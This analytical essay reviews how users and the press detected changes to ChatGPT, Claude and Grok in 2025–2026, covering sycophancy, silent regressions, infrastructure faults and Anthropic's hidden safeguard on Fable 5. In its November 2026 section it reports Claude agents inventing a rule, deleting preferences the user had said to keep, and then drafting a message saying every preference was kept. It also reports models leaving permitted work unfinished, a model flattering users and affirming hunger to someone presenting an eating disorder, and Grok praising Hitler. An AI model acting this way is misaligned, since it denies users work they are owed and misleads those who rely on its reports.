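OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Users soon shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they typed. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medication. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes the reply, which Bloomberg had reported: "I celebrate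 the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". By 30 April, several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had already contacted the programmer Willison (2025).

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction therefore came about two days after the flattering model was fully deployed, and the rollback was complete after about four.

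This was somewhat surprisingly fast for a quality that users can't easily judge. It helped that the change was large and sudden, so people could compare the new GPT-4o with the one they had used that week. A few users could also show everyone else the flattery in screenshots. A smaller increase in flattery might have lasted much longer, especially if users had kept giving it good ratings.

Some evidence suggests that milder flattery did last. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of 11 models that included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people brought them personal dilemmas, the models took the person's side 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. If customers like moderate flattery, vendors competing for them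 have little reason to remove all of it.

The April update was partly silent. OpenAI listed an update on 25 April and described it as making GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Readers could learn from this that the model had changed, but not that it now flattered people. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its notes had contained too little information. A user on its developer forum asked, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, when customers would get a real understanding of the model's day-to-day changes.

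OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to formally consider problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Two later faults show how much detection depends on what a vendor measures. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in answers flagged for their content. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings, and unintentionally did the same at a third, Extended, which users choose when they want more careful reasoning. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February. In the meantime, subscribers using Extended would have had trouble telling the effect of the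 change from an ordinary run of weaker answers.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default for all logged-in users, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This change was public, unlike the one in April, but users who preferred the old model had no way to keep it.

Many users complained that GPT-5 felt cold. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5's tone warmer, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash, Restores GPT-4o, and Accelerates Shift to GPT-6*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had handled the release badly. Asianet Newsable, relaying a CNBC report, quotes him as saying of the warmer version, "I like the new one much better". Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to announce subtle changes. Altman discussed the new tone with reporters, but OpenAI's model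 release notes have no entry for it.

Users now complained that the model wasn't warm enough, after complaining in April that it was too eager to please. A model can be warm without flattering people, and can kindly tell someone that a plan is bad. But a vendor that measures both warmth and flattery by asking whether users liked the answer may have trouble increasing one without the other. OpenAI kept adjusting the tone, rewriting the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make the model more conversational, then updating the model on 10 February to make it more "measured and grounded in tone".

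On 29 January OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This suggests that very few people cared enough about a particular version to select it, but only paying users could do so, as with o3 and GPT-4.5. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. The Decoder also reports that users largely ignored the model menu.

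Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. If the 0.1% were of 500 million users, it would be half a million people a day.

### Attachment to a version or to a brand

The complaints about GPT-5 show that some users noticed a change in the model's manner and cared about it. It is harder to tell how many did, because angry people have more reason to post. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are normally negative, and a change prompts 20 extra complaints while everyone else posts as before. The negative share rises from 20% to 33% (40 of 120), although nobody who was already posting has changed their mind.

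Online complaints are also weak evidence about ChatGPT's other users, because people who discuss a chatbot online are probably more attached to it than those who use it to fix a spreadsheet. OpenAI changed several things at once when it released GPT-5, including the model, its tone and how ChatGPT chose between quick answers and longer reasoning. People who complained online also didn't necessarily cancel their subscriptions.

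The market argument depends on whether people become attached to a version's manner or to the brand. Users attached to the manner will notice when a vendor replaces it, which gives the vendor a reason to keep it stable, while users attached to the brand will accept whatever model comes next. The reaction to GPT-5 suggests a mixture of the two. People objected to losing a particular version, but many of them wanted OpenAI to bring it back. Apparently the company's name still mattered to them, or switching to another chatbot was too much trouble.

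Attachment of this kind also gives vendors little incentive to make their models honest. Users who defended GPT-4o mostly missed the way it talked to them. A vendor might well satisfy them with a model that copied its tone but deceived people more often.

### GPT-6 Luna in October 2026

By 2026 free users had little say in which model they got. In August OpenAI moved them, along with subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows that this name already covered two versions. Ordinary chats in ChatGPT used the August version, while the office and programming tools still used the July version. OpenAI distinguished them by month in its system card.

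GPT-6 followed on 7 October, and OpenAI began extending it to Free and Go users the next day. Those users got GPT-6 Luna, while most paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI called both "GPT-6" in its announcement, so two people who praised or criticised GPT-6 in ChatGPT might have been using different models.

Three weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna with a new version under the same name. In a note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI described more concise answers and less "overly flattering language". The change applied to Free and Go users and to people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only after using up their allowance of GPT-6 messages, so a subscriber could move from one model to another within an afternoon.

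OpenAI published an addendum to the model's system card the same day. According to Infobae, it shows the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI gave these results only in a chart, but the addendum's tables include scores on HealthBench and on a similar test about mental health.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
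| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |

Every score fell, and the largest relative drop was on the hard questions, where the new version scored about a sixth lower than its predecessor. On MentalHealthBench, OpenAI reports a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's was similar, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in 40. Answers were 12% shorter, which leaves less room for useful advice, but OpenAI had already adjusted the main HealthBench score for length. Unless that adjustment was too small, the shorter answers probably don't explain the whole drop.

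The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Free ChatGPT users were better off than in August, though worse off than in mid-October. The trade may have been reasonable, since a model that flatters less might do people more good than one that scores two points higher on health questions. Customers could look up measurements of what had got worse. But as the technology site Mixed pointed out, OpenAI's note included no sample conversations or comparative results for flattery, so customers had to take that improvement on trust.

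Even published measurements need caution. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. The reported rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Outsiders can't easily check which figures are right because the tests are OpenAI's own.

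### Who among free users would have known

A free user could have learned of the extra errors from the addendum on the day of the change, but few people read addenda to system cards. OpenAI didn't mention errors in its note on the update. Its separate release notes for ChatGPT, as of 31 October, didn't include the update, though they had an entry for 29 October about larger usage allowances for some paying customers.

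Tom's Guide told its French readers about the shorter and less flattering answers but not about the errors. Infobae put the errors in its headline on 2 November, four days after the change, so its Spanish-speaking readers were better informed.

Users could hardly have told from the answers alone whether the new version made more errors. If the share of answers with an error had risen from 10% to 12%, a tester would have needed to check about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A person who asked ten questions a day would have had about 210 answers from the first version before OpenAI replaced it, and would have checked few of them. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so a wrong answer may look as good as a right one. Users who noticed that the answers were shorter might have thought the change was an improvement.

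OpenAI had been more open about good news. In June it publicised better HealthBench scores for the free model and said the rate of health answers it flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen 71% in two months, as Search Engine Journal reported. In August it announced that GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers containing a factual error about 62% less often than the model it replaced, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). When HealthBench scores fell in October, OpenAI included the figures in the addendum but not in the note to users, so a reader who followed only the announcements would have seen the free model's record on health improve all year.

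This falls short of OpenAI's promise, after the flattery episode, to explain known limitations so that users could "understand the good and the bad". OpenAI did so for a voice update in June 2025, but its notes on the Instant models between January and May 2026 list no known faults in their answers, and neither does the note of 29 October.

The addendum does show progress in how quickly OpenAI publishes its measurements. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, it announced the change at once but published the measurements 24 days later, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A year later, it published the measurements for another update, including the unfavourable ones, on the day of that update. Journalists and researchers could use them immediately, even if most users never heard of them.

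### The four questions

In April 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further, and it could reverse the change in a day because the earlier version still existed. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with a model with a different name, though the app was still called ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't explain in its note on GPT-6 Luna whether the shorter answers came from more training or from new instructions, so users can't guess what else may have changed.

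Users noticed the flattery in about two days and the loss of GPT-4o almost immediately. Anyone who read the addendum knew about the extra errors in GPT-6 Luna right away, but most free users may well not notice them before the version is replaced.

GPT-4o's earlier record was little help in predicting its flattery after the April update. OpenAI had updated the model several times without a comparable uproar, and although the company had far more data than any user, it expected the April change to be subtle. Its testers' impressions of the new version were a better guide than its experience with the old ones. GPT-6 Luna changed less. The results of its first two versions were within about two points of each other on three of the four HealthBench measures, though not on the hard questions. The first version's record was therefore still useful to anyone who knew to allow for some decline.

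OpenAI had to reverse the April update, explain itself twice and add tests to its launch process. In August it had to keep an old model running for another six months. Neither episode seems to have stopped ChatGPT from growing. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and Altman gave a figure of 800 million that October.

Reputation may still have had an effect, because the total reflects arrivals as well as departures. ChatGPT was gaining about 1.9 million users a day, so if 1% of the 500 million had left in April because of the flattery, growth would have replaced them within three days. Measuring the damage would require knowing how many users ChatGPT would have had without the episode.

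Newcomers also make the total less informative. At least 300 million of October's 800 million weekly users can't have been weekly users in April, so their arrival isn't evidence of how people react to a fault they have experienced. And many users pay nothing. If a company cancelled 10,000 subscriptions, the loss would affect OpenAI's margin, and therefore *q*, but would be too small to notice in a count of hundreds of millions.

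The growth figures are also hard to interpret because reputation may have influenced OpenAI before anyone left. If OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o quickly because it feared losing users, that would help explain why few of them left. The figures fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which most users didn't care.

OpenAI's responses are more informative than its user numbers. It acted within days when users complained loudly about flattery and about the loss of a model they liked. The consequences for milder flattery have been slower to arrive and may come from a court. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding features that made ChatGPT extremely agreeable in order to keep people using it. The extra errors in GPT-6 Luna, which users could hardly see, led to no visible reversal. Releasebot's list of OpenAI's model notes up to 16 November shows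 no further change to the free model.

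## Claude, 2025–2026

Anthropic had three public disputes over changes to Claude between August 2025 and June 2026. The first two were about faults it had introduced mostly by accident. The third was about a limit it had deliberately built into a new model and hidden from the people it affected. In November 2026 some customers accused Anthropic of weakening Claude's work again, which the company denied.

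### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late August. It found three separate faults in the systems that run its models and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which it had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

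On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was the hardest to find. Claude's serving software picks each token from a list of likely candidates. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely, so the best candidate sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August it removed the workaround after deploying a rewrite that it thought had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes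 returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected two other models.

The misrouting affected users very unevenly. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have had to send about 45 to have a 30% chance of being affected, and those affected would usually have got only one bad answer. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and one programmer could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

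The faults also affected customers differently depending on where they bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect either service. Monitoring studies have found that outside hosts change open-weight models more often than OpenAI changes its own, but these faults affected Anthropic's direct customers most.

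Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still complete a test task correctly. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change it had made that day.

In a post dated 9 September, Willison (2025) reproduced a notice in which Anthropic told users about two of the faults and listed both as resolved. That was five weeks after the misrouting began, or half as long as a typical version stays the newest in its line. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had identified all the root causes by 12 September.

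Some users had suspected Anthropic of serving a worse model to save money. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the technical detail in Anthropic's account makes the denial more believable. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken "a notable hit".

### Claude Code in spring 2026

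Complaints about Claude Code began again in March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
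|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted repeatedly in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested Claude there would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's default effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. When users complained, it added reminders that they could switch back, but most stayed on the default.

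The deletion of earlier reasoning was partly a mistake. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume an idle session. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some of them reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. When Anthropic later asked its own models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

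The new instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic ran broader tests during its investigation and removed the instruction after one showed a 3% drop. A customer could hardly have measured an effect of that size. Reliably detecting a fall in Claude's success rate from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it, or nearly five months for each period at 20 tasks a day.

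Customers noticed the combined effect anyway. The company blog Gaugr reports that a senior director at the chip maker AMD wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Fortune was covering the complaints by 14 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change, and reset all subscribers' usage limits. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were about real problems, but that the models themselves hadn't caused them.

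After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of the systems its customers use. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first, and it again struggled to tell reports of real faults from ordinary complaints. This may be less damning than it looks, because the new faults were in the Claude Code program and not in the servers. Still, in both cases users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. That gives the market argument some support, but the users couldn't tell what had changed, and some suspected Anthropic of something it denies doing.

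### A safeguard that users could not see

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra safeguards, went on general sale. Classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) checked each request to Fable 5 for dangerous topics, such as cybersecurity. If a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's apps passed it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and told the user. API customers got a refusal and could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

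Anthropic used different safeguards for requests about developing frontier AI models, specifically those about building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Willison (2026) and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduce the original wording of the system card. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Fable 5 would answer, but less effectively. To do this, Anthropic could change the user's prompt, add steering vectors (sets of numbers that push a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune the model slightly further.

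Press accounts disagreed about how Fable 5's restriction worked and whether Anthropic had disclosed it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation hadn't disclosed the restriction. The original card contradicts both claims. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard there, on page 13 of 319 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, and used rerouting for the visible safeguards, not for this one. Goldman (2026) described the arrangement correctly in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

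Anthropic replaced the passage in the *System Card* (2026) on 11 June and recorded this in a list of changes, but the cover still has the original date. The current card also lacks Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The estimate is a small average over all customers, but the share of requests weakened at the affected organisations could easily have been hundreds of times that average. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, those affected would have had about 30% of theirs weakened. The real share was probably lower, since companies that build AI models are likely to be heavy users.

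### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and the case against

Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to speed up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies Anthropic most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break that ban.

Anthropic had a separate reason for keeping the safeguard hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time and leads to more false alarms. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, "with very few false positives". An honest machine learning student would then be less likely to lose access to Fable 5 by mistake.

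Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Ball also thought the policy would strengthen the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. Engadget notes that researchers also worried they had paid for work that Fable 5 hadn't properly done.

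The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that such a small number of weakened answers could worry so many people because an AI researcher could never know whether a particular request was affected. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of Claude's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and that every weakened answer is noticeably poor. The safeguard would then account for about one in 70 poor answers across all traffic, but more than four in five for a team that triggered it with 10% of its requests. A researcher who suspected the safeguard could be right or wildly wrong, and had no way to find out.

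Thezvi accepted Anthropic's right to restrict the model but thought the secrecy was a serious mistake. He thought openly moving ten times as many requests to Opus 4.8 would have done less damage, because those customers would still have had a good model and known which one it was. He also reminded the critics that all AI companies train their models to hold back in ways users can't see. But that training affects everyone who uses a model, while a hidden filter affects only some requests, so a customer who tests the model on ordinary tasks learns nothing about how it handles the restricted ones.

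### The reversal, and what disclosure had to do with it

On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they did for the other subjects. It warned that there would be more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. Users of Fable 5 were already getting many false alarms in other subjects. When a journalist at Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" that Wednesday, the question triggered a downgrade.

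Anthropic seems to have acted to protect its reputation, since it dropped the policy before most customers could have felt any effect. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, as Goldman reports, so it had particular reason to avoid a scandal. The critics also included former employees, as well as AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and their opinions probably matter more to the company than their subscriptions do.

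But the critics only knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had told them. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* noted that Anthropic could have left it out of the system card and users would have had trouble detecting it. Outside monitoring would probably have missed it too, since routine test prompts don't involve training large models.

Vendors may therefore have learned the wrong lesson from the reaction. Suppose another company wants to do the same thing, expects an outcry if it says so, and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will find out if it doesn't. Staying silent then carries less expected harm unless being caught would hurt the company more than ten times as much as disclosure would. It might well, because customers would wonder what else the company was hiding. Employees would also know about the safeguard, and one of them might talk.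 Still, the company that disclosed the practice faced a backlash within hours and might have avoided one for years by keeping quiet, which is awkward for the market argument.

The card's new wording is a hopeful sign. In it, Anthropic explains what happens to flagged requests in its apps and API, so the outcry at least didn't lead the company to disclose less about this safeguard.

### What a benchmark score for Fable 5 measured

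Even the visible safeguards made Fable 5 hard to evaluate, because some answers under its name came from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers dealt with this. The table combines some of their results with Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench, a test of programming and other command-line tasks.

| Test | What the testers counted | Score |
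|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused | 93.18% |
| GPQA Diamond | Every refusal as a failure | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (general business tasks) | Opus 4.8's answers to refused questions | 75.14% |
| Vals Index | Every refusal as a failure | 74.92% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | Only tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Only tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
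| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5, with 20.9% of attempts passed to Opus 4.8 | 84.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus 4.8 throughout | 82.7% |

Whether Opus 4.8's answers counted toward Fable 5's score hardly mattered for general business tasks, but excluding them on the GPQA science questions moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Its GPQA score fell by 37.6 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

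Both ways of counting are valid. A company that wants to know how well the product will answer its questions should include the answers from Opus 4.8, while a researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do should leave them out. But when testers publish a score without explaining their method, readers can't tell which way they counted. Testers who used Claude Code also had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered, because the answers didn't show it.

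Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time. The question about protein got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article that week. A launch-day score therefore applied to Fable 5 with its classifiers at a particular setting, and could go out of date even if the weights didn't change. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

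The hidden safeguard would probably have had little effect on these scores, because few benchmarks involve helping to build a frontier AI system. On a test that did, the hidden safeguard would have been worse than the visible safeguards, because testers would have had no log to search and no way to correct the result.

### The accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the most prominent claims.

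Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generating models, built one with Claude's help and another with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, then compared them. The Claude-assisted model still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the other produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it had described. He made only one attempt with each assistant, on a single project, so the difference could also have come from chance or an ordinary mistake.

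Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, used Neon to check his company's code for sabotage by Anthropic's models. According to Neon, Claude had made the matching system ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone. This audit is weak evidence because the question was leading and Neon is a competitor's product. Kozloski then published a timeline that an engineer had compiled from work logs, messages and code history, though Neon had summarised it.

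According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude in October to keep every preference that didn't reduce accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within hours its helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, along with skin tone. Claude later told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but another agent deleted them the same day. In November Claude drafted a message to the lead saying that every preference was included. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

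According to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), Anthropic representative Edwin Arbus replied on 28 November, denying that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' tasks. He suggested that reports of unfinished work might come from excessive caution. During long jobs, Claude sometimes makes up rules and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic had seen this in its own work, including with Opus 5.5. Arbus also called June's hidden safeguard a mistake.

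Anthropic had found a related weakness when testing its newer Mythos 5.2. In 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium complexity, the model stopped without running an experiment. In repeated programming tests, it left achievable work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

Keeper's timeline fits Arbus's explanation fairly well. The helper agents seem to have invented a rule and passed it to one another. The rule also removed preferences that mentioned freckles, which suggests a clumsy filter more than an ideological one. But if the timeline is accurate, Claude still overrode an instruction and then told people it hadn't, which would matter to a customer whether or not anyone had trained it to do so.

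Anthropic did confirm one deliberate restriction, which was that it had trained Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in a way that holds back certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. It said this shouldn't interfere with ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. Users now see a message when a request is blocked, but a model can't easily notify them about an ability that its training held back. Customers know the restriction exists, as they did in June, but would again have trouble telling when they had run into it.

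### The four questions

In these episodes, Anthropic changed servers, default settings, the handling of earlier reasoning, a system prompt and a set of filters. None of the episodes began with the company replacing one model with another under the same name. A customer who considered only Claude's weights would have seen almost no change.

Users suspected the faults of 2025 and 2026 within days or weeks, but didn't learn the causes until Anthropic explained them. Only Anthropic could examine the servers, and it had to diagnose the faults first. Users learned of the restriction on Fable 5 within a few hours because Anthropic announced it. Without the announcement, they might not have detected it while the model was still available.

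Customers could not have predicted the hidden safeguard from Claude's earlier record or from Anthropic's assurances. Willison believed it was the first intervention of this sort that Anthropic had announced. On 23 April 2026, in its account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Forty-seven days later it released a model that gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests. Anthropic had made the April statement in reply to complaints about declining quality and may have considered a safeguard against misuse a separate matter, but a customer who took the statement literally would have been wrong.

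It is hard to estimate how many customers Anthropic lost. Some users said online that they had cancelled, but their posts don't show the total. Anthropic's total revenue is poor evidence because growth can hide departures, as with ChatGPT's user numbers. Anthropic also suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 under a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records, so a fall in sales that month could have had nothing to do with the hidden safeguard.

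The spring faults would allow a better estimate, because they affected Claude Code but not the API. If the share of customers leaving rose more among Claude Code subscribers than among API customers in March and April, the difference would be a rough measure of how many subscribers left because of the faults. Anthropic presumably has these figures, but it would have to allow for other differences between the two groups, since a subscriber can cancel with a click while an API customer may have to rewrite software.

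Anthropic did face other consequences. It gave subscribers fresh usage limits in April, accepted more false alarms in June, and lost some trust. Thezvi had warned in June that researchers would suspect sabotage whenever Claude's work on machine learning looked odd. Five months later, Anthropic had released several newer models and given up the hidden safeguard, but it still had to answer for it when customers complained about Opus 5.5. Distrust carried over to newer models unusually strongly, which fits the theory that buyers should be slowest to forgive faults they can't check for themselves. Such a penalty can also be imprecise, since the safeguard may have had nothing to do with the work customers were complaining about.

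## Grok, 2025–2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI. People can use it in its own app, through an API, or on the social network X, where its account publicly answers posts that mention it, so anyone can see and share a bad answer. Grok caused four scandals between February 2025 and January 2026, which makes it a good test of whether repeated failures become associated with a brand and harm it.

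### Three changes to the prompt

Three of the scandals began when someone at xAI changed the instructions that Grok received along with users' posts.

| Date in 2025 | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 23 February | Ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee acted without asking | Unknown |
| 14 May | Brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorised change | A few hours |
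| 7–8 July | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A code update brought back old instructions | 16 hours |

Users found the February instruction because Grok 3 had a setting that displayed the model's reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI "pushed the change without asking" and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture (quoted in Reason, 2025). xAI reversed the change once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

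In May 2025, people who asked Grok about a baseball player or a picture of a dog got long replies about a supposed genocide of white South Africans, a far-right conspiracy theory. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't say who it was.

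The problem may have lasted longer than those few hours. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the altered prompt had also told the model to distrust mainstream accounts in general, although its source for the wording is Grok itself. Either xAI had restored the old prompt by 15 May and something else was wrong, or the fault outlasted the replies about South Africa that had made it obvious.

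xAI traced the July posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the outdated instructions that the update brought back. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremist posts, it therefore produced more of the same. xAI noticed in the morning, but the update stayed live for 16 hours. In May the company had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

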